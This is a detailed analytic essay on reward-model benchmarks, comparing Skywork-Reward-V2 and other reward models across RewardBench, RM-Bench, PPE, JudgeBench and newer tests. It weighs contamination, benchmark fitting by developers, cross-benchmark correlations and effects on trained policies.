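V2-Llama-8B and V2-Qwen3-8B had the same training pairs, yet on RM-Bench's hard comparisons the first scores 86.5 and the second 70.1. Wang suggests that something in Llama's own pretraining may have interacted with the preference data. (The essay gives gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but those compare Qwen with the 40M model. On the same data they are 10.2 and 6.6.)

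Liu and colleagues report these scores for six of the V2 models:

| Backbone | RM-Bench hard | RM-Bench overall | Average of Skywork's seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8 | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.7 | 78.7 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.8 | 81.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.9 | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5 | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.1 | 82.6 | 79.3 |

The Llama models have an advantage over the Qwen models only at 8B. The Llama average rises by 8.7 points from 3B to 8B, while the Qwen average rises by 1.5 points from 4B to 8B.

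Leaked benchmark answers in the backbone's training data are an unlikely cause. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, three months before RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench appeared, so Meta can't have trained it on their answer pairs. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, so it could have trained Qwen3 on them. Both companies may have trained on the older prompts that these benchmarks reuse.

A third backbone makes the Llama result look less strange. Skywork trained Gemma 2 9B on its curated data and got an average of 82.8, about halfway between the two 8B models, with 86.1 on RM-Bench and 82.0 on PPE correctness. So high scores don't depend on Llama, and Qwen3 8B may simply be a poor backbone for this purpose. (The Gemma result needs some caution, because the same table gives scores for two older models that differ from Skywork's main table by several points.)

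It is also possible that the data suits Llama 3.1 8B in particular. Skywork used a preliminary version of that model to measure progress during the project. If the reward models that filtered the pairs had the same backbone, they would have kept pairs that are easy for that backbone to learn from. Liu and colleagues don't name the filters' backbone, so this is a guess.

### A model that beats the judges behind its labels

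Skywork's combined judge, built from the language models that helped label the data, averages 86.0 across the seven benchmarks. V2-Llama-8B averages 85.8 and its 40M version 88.6. It seems suspicious for a small model to outscore the large ones that helped label its training data.

But the judges were given similar human-labelled pairs as examples when they labelled. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-checked pairs in several ways and compared the results with the human labels. On objective pairs, the labels matched 75% of the time with language models alone, 87% with human curation, and 93% when the prompt also included similar human-labelled pairs. If the combined judge was tested on the benchmarks without such examples, the 40M model learned from better labels than the judge could produce on its own. A model trained on millions of labels can also average out some of their random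 errors.

Another flaw in the comparison is that the judges Skywork tested are probably not quite the group that labelled the released models' data. The current version of the paper lists GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the labelling models, but both came out in August 2025, a month after the V2 release.

The RM-Bench results are still hard to explain this way. The 40M model scores 96.0 and the combined judge scores 89.0, although the task is to find factual and coding errors, which large language models should be good at when they have a chance to reason.

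On PPE preference, V2-Llama-8B predicts 77.3% of individual users' votes and the 40M model 79.8%. In Skywork's relabelling experiment, people working without language models matched the earlier human label on only 76% of subjective pairs. That experiment used different pairs and instructions, but its result suggests that almost 80% is close to the limit for predicting a stranger's choice, or beyond it.

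Training on Chatbot Arena votes helps on PPE preference, which uses votes from the same website. Of the reward models that Skywork trained on single public datasets, the two trained on Arena votes scored highest. A model can learn what Arena users like without having seen the test conversations, so this needn't be contamination, but part of a high score may reflect the taste of one website's users. The better of the two models still scored eight points below V2-Llama-8B, so Arena votes alone don't account for V2-Llama-8B's score.

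### Skywork's overlap checks and what they miss

Before training, Skywork filtered its data for 13-word matches with benchmark prompts. About 23% of the matches were false alarms, such as common phrases. Liu and colleagues say they allowed no overlap in the human-checked pairs.

Skywork later ran a wider check that looked for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in both the prompts and the answers, then used a large Qwen model to judge whether each match was real. The check found no real contamination among the new matches. The Qwen model's version number dates it to July 2025, so Skywork probably ran this check after the release. If so, it was an audit of the data and didn't affect how the released models were trained.

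A 13-word filter can't match a prompt with fewer than 13 words, such as "Name a color of the rainbow" from RewardBench 2. The wider check closes most of that gap, but both checks depend on identical wording. Take these two questions:

- A train leaves at 3 pm and covers 120 km at 60 km/h. When does it arrive?
- If a train departs at 3 pm, what time will it reach a town 120 km away at 60 km/h?

They are the same problem, but they share at most three words in a row. Wang notes that a language model can produce such rewordings with almost no effort. Multiple-choice questions can also go undetected if someone shuffles the options or writes "a." instead of "A)", at least when the question is short.

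Text checks can't detect choices a team made by looking at benchmark scores. If Skywork had tried two sources of coding data and kept the one that did better on RM-Bench, the training data would be fitted to RM-Bench even if it contained none of the benchmark's items. Liu and colleagues say they chose the best model in each round by its accuracy on human-labelled pairs, which limits this risk. But they also measured benchmark averages while developing the data, and they don't say whether those averages influenced any decision.

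### RewardBench 2 as a partial holdout

RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, after most of Skywork's nine months of annotation. Skywork left it out of its main data experiments because it didn't exist yet, so most decisions about the data can't have depended on it. It is still only a partial holdout, because Skywork may have made some final choices after it came out and the benchmark's domains resemble those of the first RewardBench.

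V2-Llama-8B leads the best earlier model by less than half as many points on RewardBench 2 as on RM-Bench or PPE correctness. One would expect this if Skywork had fitted its data to the older benchmarks, but a one-point gain on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a one-point gain on another.

The best earlier scores left 23 points to gain on RewardBench 2 and 36 on PPE correctness. RewardBench 2 also has a stricter scoring rule, since a model must rate the correct answer above three wrong ones at once, and this can make a small improvement look larger. If the comparisons were independent, raising accuracy on single pairs from 90% to 92% would add about five points to the RewardBench 2 score.

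A fairer comparison is the share of a model's errors that V2-Llama-8B eliminates. The table gives this share against the best of the 24 earlier models, and against Skywork's original 8B model, which has the same backbone:

| Benchmark | Lead over best earlier model | Share of its errors | Gain over Skywork's first 8B model | Share of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 7.4 | 32% | 11.0 | 41% |
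| JudgeBench | 9.8 | 33% | 18.0 | 47% |
| PPE preference | 13.1 | 37% | 15.2 | 40% |
| PPE correctness | 19.0 | 53% | 23.1 | 58% |
| RM-Bench | 17.4 | 71% | 21.0 | 74% |

By this measure, RewardBench 2 looks much like JudgeBench and PPE preference, which had both been public for months. V2 gained 11 points with the same backbone on mostly unseen prompts, which is strong evidence that its general ability improved.

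Skywork-Reward-V2's scores on RM-Bench and PPE correctness stand out. Both benchmarks take their prompts from old public test sets in mathematics and code, which people have had years to copy into preference data, so the model may have trained on some of them. Skywork's annotators also prioritized pairs with a checkable answer, and a third of the dataset concerns code, so a real improvement could also be largest on these two tests. The scores alone don't show how much is due to leaked prompts and how much to real improvement.

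### People's judgments and trained policies

Skywork also tested V2 on a private set of human preferences. V2-Llama-8B matched the human preference 81.2% of the time, V2-Qwen3-4B 75.6%, GPT-4o 74.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.1%. The set could not have leaked through a public dataset, but Liu and colleagues do not give its size or labelling instructions. If Skywork's annotators labelled it by the same rules as the training data, V2 had an advantage over GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not trained on those rules. The comparison also includes no earlier reward model.

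Wang had complained that the paper didn't test whether V2 helps to train a language model. The current version does. Skywork trained two policies by reinforcement learning with different reward models, and averaged the results over four tests of chat quality:

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork's 8B v0.2 (2024) | 31.6 | 45.9 |
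| Skywork's 27B v0.2 (2024) | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2-Qwen3-4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2-Llama-8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| The backbone developer's own chat model | 40.2 | 51.2 |

Both V2 models beat the two 2024 models with either policy. V2-Llama-8B also comes first with the Qwen policy, so it can do well with a policy from outside its own family.

The improvement over the 27B model is 6.5 points for the Llama policy and 3.3 for the Qwen policy. Liu and colleagues give no error ranges, and they took the training prompts from their own preference pool. Language models grade the answers on these tests, and V2 itself learned from language models' labels, so it may partly have taught the policies to write what such graders like. The experiment didn't include V2-Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't show whether V2-Llama-8B's large lead over that model on RM-Bench matters in training.

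A training test adds information that ranking accuracy can't supply. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy in which each answer $y$ has a score that determines its probability $\pi(y)$. In the simplest case, training changes that score at the rate

$$\pi(y)\left(r(y) - V\right)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $V$ the policy's current average reward. An answer that the policy almost never gives has a tiny $\pi(y)$, so overrating it does little harm at first. Underrating a mediocre but common answer can even help, because the policy might otherwise settle on it and take a long time to find a better one. Accuracy counts all of these errors equally. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that take the harm into account, and these usually predicted training results better, though sometimes still weakly.

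### Tests from 2026

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) was released in May 2026, after V2, so it can't have influenced V2's data. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can adapt to what a particular user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same question, in styles that clearly differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.

For each answer, a language model wrote a request that only that answer suits. One item asks what armed robbery is. A lawyer drafting a document should get a terse, formal definition, while someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers should get a long, casual explanation. Each request also has two rewordings, to test whether the reward model still ranks the answers the same way.

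| Model | Pairs right | Best of four right |
|---|---|---|
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, ranking all four answers | 69.8 | 49.3 |
| V2-Llama-8B | 68.0 | 46.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, answering yes or no to each answer | 67.1 | 44.3 |
| Skywork's first 8B model (2024) | 64.7 | 42.1 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 61.9 | 38.2 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 |

The five scalar models in this table rank in the same order as on RewardBench 2, except that V2-Qwen3-8B ranks above V2-Llama-8B. The margins are much smaller. V2-Llama-8B beats URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B by 10.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 20.8 on RM-Bench, but by only 0.7 on RMGAP, a gap that could be due to chance.

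The RMGAP result shows that V2's improvement carries over only weakly to a task where the right choice depends on the user. It doesn't prove that V2's other scores are inflated, because all four answers in RMGAP are meant to be correct, while V2's training data consists mostly of pairs in which one answer is objectively better. RMGAP also has a weakness, since language models wrote all the requests and answers and did most of the quality control. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the items by hand.

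One advantage of the scalar models over the large Qwen judge is that their rankings change less often when a request is reworded. V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings of a request 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

V2-Llama-8B did worse on a task further from its training data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested it on 291 pairs of answers in which only one answer used stored facts about the user. The model agreed with people's preferences in 52.9% of pairs, while always choosing the answer without stored facts would have scored 55.0%. When the stored facts were in its input, the model preferred the answer that used them in 81% of pairs, compared with 45% for people. A developer who chose V2-Llama-8B for its benchmark rank could end up with an assistant that brings up personal details too often.

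Benchmark rank also predicts biases only roughly. Fein and colleagues measured how often a reward model that could pick the right answer on its own switched to a wrong one because the user had suggested it. V2-Llama-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, switched 31% of the time, and V2-Qwen3-8B 24%. Ai2's 8B model switched 58% of the time and the smallest V2 model 43%, even though Ai2's model scores more than ten points higher on RewardBench 2. On another measure, whether a reward model prefers confident wording when the answer is right, V2-Llama-8B came first, but Ai2's model beat V2-Qwen3-8B.

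Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared scores on the original RewardBench with social judgments for a different set of 24 models. The highest RewardBench score in that set is 95.0, so it doesn't include V2-Llama-8B. RewardBench rank had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics, and 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes. The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, weak evidence that higher-ranked models did worse. Among the 13 purpose-built reward models, the correlation with accuracy fell to 0.48 and was no longer statistically significant.

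## What the rank changes say about fitting to one benchmark

A reward model can rank lower on another benchmark than on RewardBench for four reasons. Its training data may overlap with RewardBench (contamination). Its developer may have used RewardBench scores to choose the training data or the version to release. It may have ranked above models of nearly equal quality by chance. Or the other benchmark may measure something different. The first two are forms of fitting to RewardBench, while the last two would occur even if no developer had looked at it.

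### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Where a RewardBench lead should last | Where it should shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Benchmarks that reuse RewardBench's prompts, such as RM-Bench | Benchmarks with new prompts, such as RewardBench 2 |
| Choosing data or versions by score | Benchmarks that test similar skills | Benchmarks that test other skills |
| Chance | Nowhere in particular | Everywhere, by a small amount |
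| Benchmarks that measure different things | Benchmarks that test similar skills | Benchmarks that test other skills |

A model's rank can change between benchmarks because its developers selected it by its RewardBench score or because the benchmarks measure different things, and one model's ranks can't show which. A better test is to look at models that nobody tuned to RewardBench, which should also change rank if the benchmarks simply measure different things.

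Contamination fits Skywork's results badly. The 27B v0.2 model stays near the top on RewardBench 2, where most prompts are new, and falls furthest on RM-Bench, which shares many prompts with RewardBench. Removing most of the known overlap didn't lower its RewardBench score either. There is a further clue in the experiment in which Liu and colleagues at Skywork trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets. Magpie Ultra, the dataset that Ai2 had warned about, gave a RewardBench score of only 68.1, fourth from the bottom. The three other Magpie datasets gave 87.4 to 87.8. (Skywork may have removed the overlapping prompts before this experiment, which would make the clue weaker.)

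Chance can reorder the top-ranked models, but it shouldn't repeatedly produce the same pattern. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a smaller Gemma model on Skywork's data with five random seeds, they got nearly the same RM-Bench profile as Skywork's 27B model.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several finished models also tends to inflate the reported score through luck. Suppose a developer trains eight equally good versions and releases the one with the highest RewardBench score. With a standard error of half a point, the winner would score about 0.7 points above its true level if the errors were independent, and less in practice because all eight versions are scored on the same pairs. In early 2025, 0.7 points was nearly the whole gap between first and fourth place. The choice of training data can explain differences of five or ten points, which are too large to come from this kind of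 luck.

### One backbone, two datasets

The cleanest evidence on the effect of training data comes from the appendix of *RewardBench 2*. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models and published scores on several benchmarks for 17 of them. Four of the 17 have the same backbone (Tulu 3 8B SFT, Ai2's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B), the same learning rate and one pass over the data, but differ in their preference pairs. The Tulu set has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork's 2024 set has about 80,000.

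| Benchmark | Tulu data | Tulu data, second run | Skywork data | Both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.8 | 78.7 | 87.1 | 85.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 65.8 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 66.9 | 67.3 | 66.1 | 68.4 |
| PPE preference | 63.5 | 63.4 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| PPE correctness | 60.8 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 60.8 |

Compared with the first Tulu run, Skywork's data raises scores by 8.3 points on RewardBench and 5.8 on RewardBench 2, but lowers them by 0.8 on RM-Bench, 2.5 on PPE preference and 1.3 on PPE correctness.

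Of the three losses, only the one on PPE preference is convincing. The two Tulu runs differ by 2.0 points on PPE correctness despite having the same listed settings, so a loss of 1.3 there is weak evidence. The RM-Bench loss is about the size of the sampling error. On PPE preference, the two Tulu runs are only 0.1 points apart, and a second model, trained on Skywork's data for two passes, scores 61.1. Skywork's data probably makes this backbone worse at predicting users' votes.

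A developer choosing between the models in the last two columns by RewardBench score would take the one trained on Skywork's data alone. It leads the model trained on the mixture by 1.2 points on RewardBench but trails it on the other four tests. A developer can fit to one benchmark in this way just by keeping the dataset that scores best on it, without seeing any test items or intending to game the benchmark.

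Skywork's pairs also do little harm when mixed with the Tulu pairs. Adding them raises RewardBench by 7.1 points and RewardBench 2 by 8.0, lowers PPE preference by only 0.6, and leaves PPE correctness unchanged. The problem with training on Skywork's data alone therefore seems to be mostly what that data lacks.

### Why the gain reaches RewardBench 2

The domain scores on RewardBench 2 show where the gain comes from. These are for the first Tulu run and the Skywork run. (The headings in the appendix table are in the wrong order, but the two-epoch scores also appear in another table, which gives the right one.)

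| Domain | Tulu data | Skywork data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 70.3 | 62.9 | −7.4 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 37.5 | 41.9 | +4.4 |
| Math | 62.3 | 61.2 | −1.1 |
| Safety | 78.7 | 91.1 | +12.4 |
| Focus | 59.8 | 82.6 | +22.8 |
| Ties | 51.7 | 53.7 | +2.0 |

The whole gain comes from Focus and Safety, and the other four domains together lose two points. The Skywork-trained model gets about 113 more prompts right on Focus and 35 fewer on Factuality.

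Both improved domains closely resemble parts of the first RewardBench. Focus grew out of Chat Hard, and both benchmarks test refusals. Skywork's 2024 data includes pairs aimed at each, from OffsetBias and WildGuardMix. So the model trains on skills that Ai2 tests in both benchmarks, and the improvement carries over to prompts it has never seen.

PPE has no counterpart to either domain. Its correctness test depends on spotting wrong answers, which is closer to Factuality and Math, and its preference test depends on what users like. RM-Bench has a safety domain, worth a quarter of the score. If the Skywork-trained model improved there as well, it must have scored lower in chat, mathematics or code to finish 0.8 points lower overall. The drop was plausibly in chat, because RM-Bench's chat pairs test for factual errors, but Ai2 doesn't report the domain scores needed to check this.

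The size of the RewardBench 2 gain depends on the backbone. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model and the best settings for each dataset, the gain was only 1.1 points. With all five of Ai2's small backbones, Factuality scores fell while Focus and Safety scores rose.

If fitting means a gain on one benchmark that doesn't improve the model elsewhere, most of this gain doesn't count as fitting, because better scores on new prompts about relevance and refusal are a real improvement. Skywork's data has a narrow focus that matches Ai2's idea of a good reward model.

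### High RewardBench scores that don't carry over

Other datasets raise RewardBench scores without the same benefit on RewardBench 2. In Skywork's experiment with 39 public datasets, the four highest RewardBench scores, from 87.4 to 88.1, came from Infinity-Preference and three of the Magpie datasets. The same four models rank between 16th and 20th on RewardBench 2. Of the 39 models, 25 score above 80 on RewardBench, and among those 25 the correlation between the two benchmarks is almost exactly zero. (The range is narrow, from 80.2 to 88.1, which tends to weaken any correlation.)

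The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes ranks first of the 39 models on PPE preference but scores 74.5 on RewardBench, lower than 31 of the others. A team that screened datasets by RewardBench score would have rejected this dataset early.

The Magpie results also help to judge what Skywork's selection achieved in 2024, since nearly three quarters of its pairs came from Magpie:

| Benchmark | One Magpie dataset (Llama 3.1 70B answers) | Skywork's original 8B model |
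|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.7 | 92.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 59.7 | 73.1 |
| PPE preference | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| PPE correctness | 60.0 | 60.3 |
| RM-Bench | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| JudgeBench | 63.3 | 62.0 |

Skywork's filtering and added sources are associated with 39% fewer errors on RewardBench and 33% fewer on RewardBench 2, but the two models score about the same on the other four tests. This suggests that Skywork did more than fit its data to RewardBench but did not produce a better judge in general. Ai2's experiment showed the same split, though this comparison is looser because Skywork's training procedure changed between 2024 and 2025, and the Magpie model presumably, but not certainly, has the same backbone.

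### Three bad models and a correlation of 0.94

For their 17 models, Malik and colleagues report correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between the first RewardBench and the other benchmarks. Such high correlations are hard to reconcile with the experiment above, in which one dataset changed the RewardBench score by eight points and left most of the other scores roughly unchanged.

The high figures come mainly from three models that Ai2 deliberately made bad, as a control, by training them on pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The worst scores 21.9 on RewardBench and 36.2 on PPE preference, well below the 50 expected from guessing. A model trained to prefer bad answers does badly on any sensible benchmark, so these three score far below the rest on every test, which makes any two tests appear to agree. Differences among the other 14 models make up only 7% of the total variation in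 RewardBench scores and 3% of the variation in PPE preference.

The table shows the correlation between RewardBench and each of the other benchmarks, first as Ai2 reports it and then with some models left out. The last column uses the 24-model comparison.

| Benchmark | All 17 Ai2 models | Without the 3 bad ones | Also without the 3 built on Llama's chat model | 24-model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
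| RewardBench 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| RM-Bench | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| PPE correctness | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| PPE preference | 0.94 | 0.26 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| JudgeBench | – | – | – | 0.42 |

Without the three bad models, the correlation between RewardBench and PPE preference falls from 0.94 to 0.26, though with only the 14 models left, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. Leaving out the three reward models built on Meta's chat model lowers the correlations further, because that model raises scores on every benchmark. Among the remaining 11 models, all from Ai2's Tulu line, a higher RewardBench score still goes with a higher RewardBench 2 score but gives little indication of how a model will do on the other tests.

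Ai2 built these models for downstream performance and open-ended exploration, without aiming at a leaderboard. Their ranks still change across benchmarks about as much as those of the 24 public models. This is the best evidence that large rank changes can occur without any fitting to a benchmark.

Malik and colleagues draw a different hint from their data. They see a weaker link between the two RewardBench versions among outside models than among their own, and suspect "metric capture" of the first version, meaning that developers had optimised for it. In the sets above, the correlation is 0.87 for the outside models and 0.97 for Ai2's, but most of that difference disappears once the three bad models are gone. (Their chart covers a larger and different set of models, so the hint may be stronger there.)

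Correlation also can't detect fitting to a benchmark when every team does it equally. If every team on the leaderboard had gained four points by tuning to RewardBench, the order and the correlation would stay the same. The scores themselves are more useful here. Ai2's three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B score 88.6 to 89.3 on RewardBench and 69.5 to 72.6 on RewardBench 2. Four models in the 24-model comparison have similar RewardBench scores, from 88.5 to 90.4, but score only 56.3 to 66.5 on RewardBench 2.

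We would expect that gap if several models had been fitted to the same benchmark, but it has at least two other possible causes. The four outside models have older or smaller backbones, and the backbone strongly affects scores on RewardBench 2. Ai2's models may also favor the kind of answer its benchmark rewards, even though Ai2 says it didn't tune the benchmark to them. A fair test would train one recent backbone on data collected before RewardBench existed and, separately, on data selected afterwards.

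### Picking the best of 16 answers

A benchmark that measures something different may be no less useful. To see which scores matter in practice, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, code, facts, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each reward model then picked one answer per prompt. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picked answers.

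The bad models matter here as well. Among the 17 with scores on every benchmark, the correlation is 0.91, and it falls to 0.65 without the three that Ai2 trained on swapped pairs. For the remaining 14, the benchmarks compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 results |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 |
| PPE correctness | 0.85 |
| PPE preference | 0.88 |

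RewardBench comes last, and the three benchmarks on which Skywork's data brings no gain rank above the two on which it does. Skywork's data adds eight points on RewardBench but makes the reward model worse at picking responses. In the controlled comparison, the Skywork-trained model's picks average 49.2, compared with 53.6 for the Tulu-trained model and 53.8 for the model trained on the mixture.

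The order in the table is tentative, because with 14 models the margins of error are wide, and PPE correctness shares two of its sources (MATH and IFEval) with the seven tests. The domain results are consistent with that order, though. Skywork's data lowers scores on Factuality, the RewardBench 2 domain most closely tied to best-of-16 results, and raises scores most on Focus, which has a weaker link to them. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven tests directly measures the skill behind Focus. A company whose chatbot keeps answering slightly the wrong question might value that skill more than these averages suggest.

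Ai2 also chose a weak model to write the answers. With stronger models, such as the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, so many of the 16 answers were right that choosing among them hardly mattered, and the seven tests no longer agreed with each other. The 0.87 may therefore not apply to a developer who samples from a strong model.

### Training a policy

Benchmark scores are a poorer guide to reinforcement learning, where a higher score stopped helping above a fairly low threshold. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, with each of the 17 reward models. Nine ordinary reward models from the same Tulu line, trained at least partly on Tulu pairs, raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

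Reward models with higher scores produced weaker policies. The three built on Llama's chat model have RewardBench 2 scores of about 70 or more, and their policies reached 54.5 to 56.4. Policies from the two trained on Skywork's pairs alone reached 57.0 and 58.5. Among the 14 models without swapped labels, the five with the highest RewardBench scores produced the five weakest policies, and the correlation between RewardBench score and policy performance was −0.81.

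Malik and colleagues explain the weak policies by their finding that PPO works much better when the reward model comes from the same line of models as the policy and was trained on similar prompts. The three Llama-based reward models don't meet the first condition, and the two trained only on Skywork's pairs don't meet the second, since the PPO prompts came from the Tulu set. A second setting of the KL penalty didn't close the gap for the Llama-based ones. The weak policies are therefore poor evidence that high RewardBench scores come from fitting to the benchmark. The paper advises applying a top reward model's recipe to one's own backbone instead of downloading the model.

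The Berkeley trial, which used a different policy and method, also points to a negative link. Of the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues tested in it, eight have RewardBench scores in Skywork's or Qwen's tables:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 88.3 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 1200 |
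| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 1172 |

The correlation is about −0.85. The untouched policy scored 1178, so the last four reward models made no clear difference either way.

A mismatch between reward model and policy can't fully explain the order. Skywork's 8B model has the same backbone as the policy and didn't improve it, while InternLM2-7B comes from an unrelated family and added 26 points. Fitting to RewardBench would explain the order, at least for the Skywork models. A difference in what the tests measure would also explain it, because Arena users were the judges and RewardBench has little to do with their preferences. Frick and colleagues deliberately picked reward models that scored well on RewardBench, so the link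 between RewardBench scores and Arena results could be positive over a wider range of scores.

The PPE paper reports a correlation of 0.77 between PPE's measures and the quality of the trained policies. When the Arena votes were split into categories such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the policy's quality better than its average accuracy did. The best version of this measure reached a correlation of 0.80. The paper's explanation is that a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. If so, a team that raises its benchmark average by improving two sections while a third gets worse, as Skywork's data does in Ai2's comparison, may gain rank but end up with a worse policy.

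The 2024 Skywork models can still be useful for training. In Skywork's own later trial, the 27B v0.2 model clearly improved a Qwen policy. But results vary too much with the policy and method to generalize from either trial to reinforcement learning as a whole.

### Whether Chinese developers differ

Models from elsewhere change rank just as much. These are the ranks of four of them in the 24-model comparison:

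| Model | Developer | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Nvidia, US | 5 | 1 (tied) | 1 (tied) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | University researchers, US | 13 | 13 | 15 (tied) | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | NCSOFT, South Korea | 15 | 14 | 21 | 2 | 8 | 11 (tied) |
| Starling-RM-34B | Berkeley, US | 24 | 23 | 6 | 21 | 18 (tied) | 8 (tied) |

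Large changes in rank are normal when the tests differ. Starling is last on RewardBench but sixth on PPE preference, and its last place gives no reason to suspect that its developers fitted it to RewardBench. OffsetBias is second on PPE correctness but 21st on PPE preference, although these are two halves of the same benchmark.

Nemotron and the Chinese model INF-ORM, which share a 70B Llama backbone, both hold or improve their rank on every newer benchmark, except that INF-ORM drops to third on RewardBench 2, a change well within the noise. Nemotron is the only model whose results might suggest a national difference, and INF-ORM's similar results weaken that case. The comparison includes no 27B model from outside the Chinese group, so it can't show whether an American model of that size would have fallen on RM-Bench as Skywork's did.

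Two models with 8 billion parameters allow a closer comparison because they share a backbone, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. One is Skywork's original 8B model, and the other is a reward model that Ai2 trained only on Tulu preference pairs.

| Benchmark | Ai2, Tulu data | Skywork's original 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.3 | 92.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 69.5 | 73.1 |
| RM-Bench | 70.4 | 71.8 |
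| PPE preference | 63.5 | 62.1 |
| PPE correctness | 64.2 | 60.3 |

Skywork's model scores higher than Ai2's on both RewardBench versions and lower on both PPE tests, much as in the controlled experiment. In the 24-model comparison, the Ai2 model would rank 15th on RewardBench and second on PPE correctness, just behind INF-ORM. Different teams ran the two models, so gaps of a point or two may not be meaningful. The difference tracks the training data, and an American laboratory that trains on Skywork's preference pairs gets the same pattern of scores as Skywork.

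Every team also had the same incentive to make choices based on RewardBench scores, because it was the standard benchmark for most of 2024. *Skywork-Reward* describes using it to compare datasets and loss functions, and other teams may well have done the same without reporting it.

The pattern looks Chinese mostly because the dataset of one Chinese company, Skywork, spread so widely that any quirk in it recurs among the leading models. Chinese models trained on other data show the opposite pattern. InternLM2-20B and Qwen2.5-RM-72B, both trained on large datasets unrelated to Skywork's, do better on PPE correctness than their RewardBench scores would suggest.
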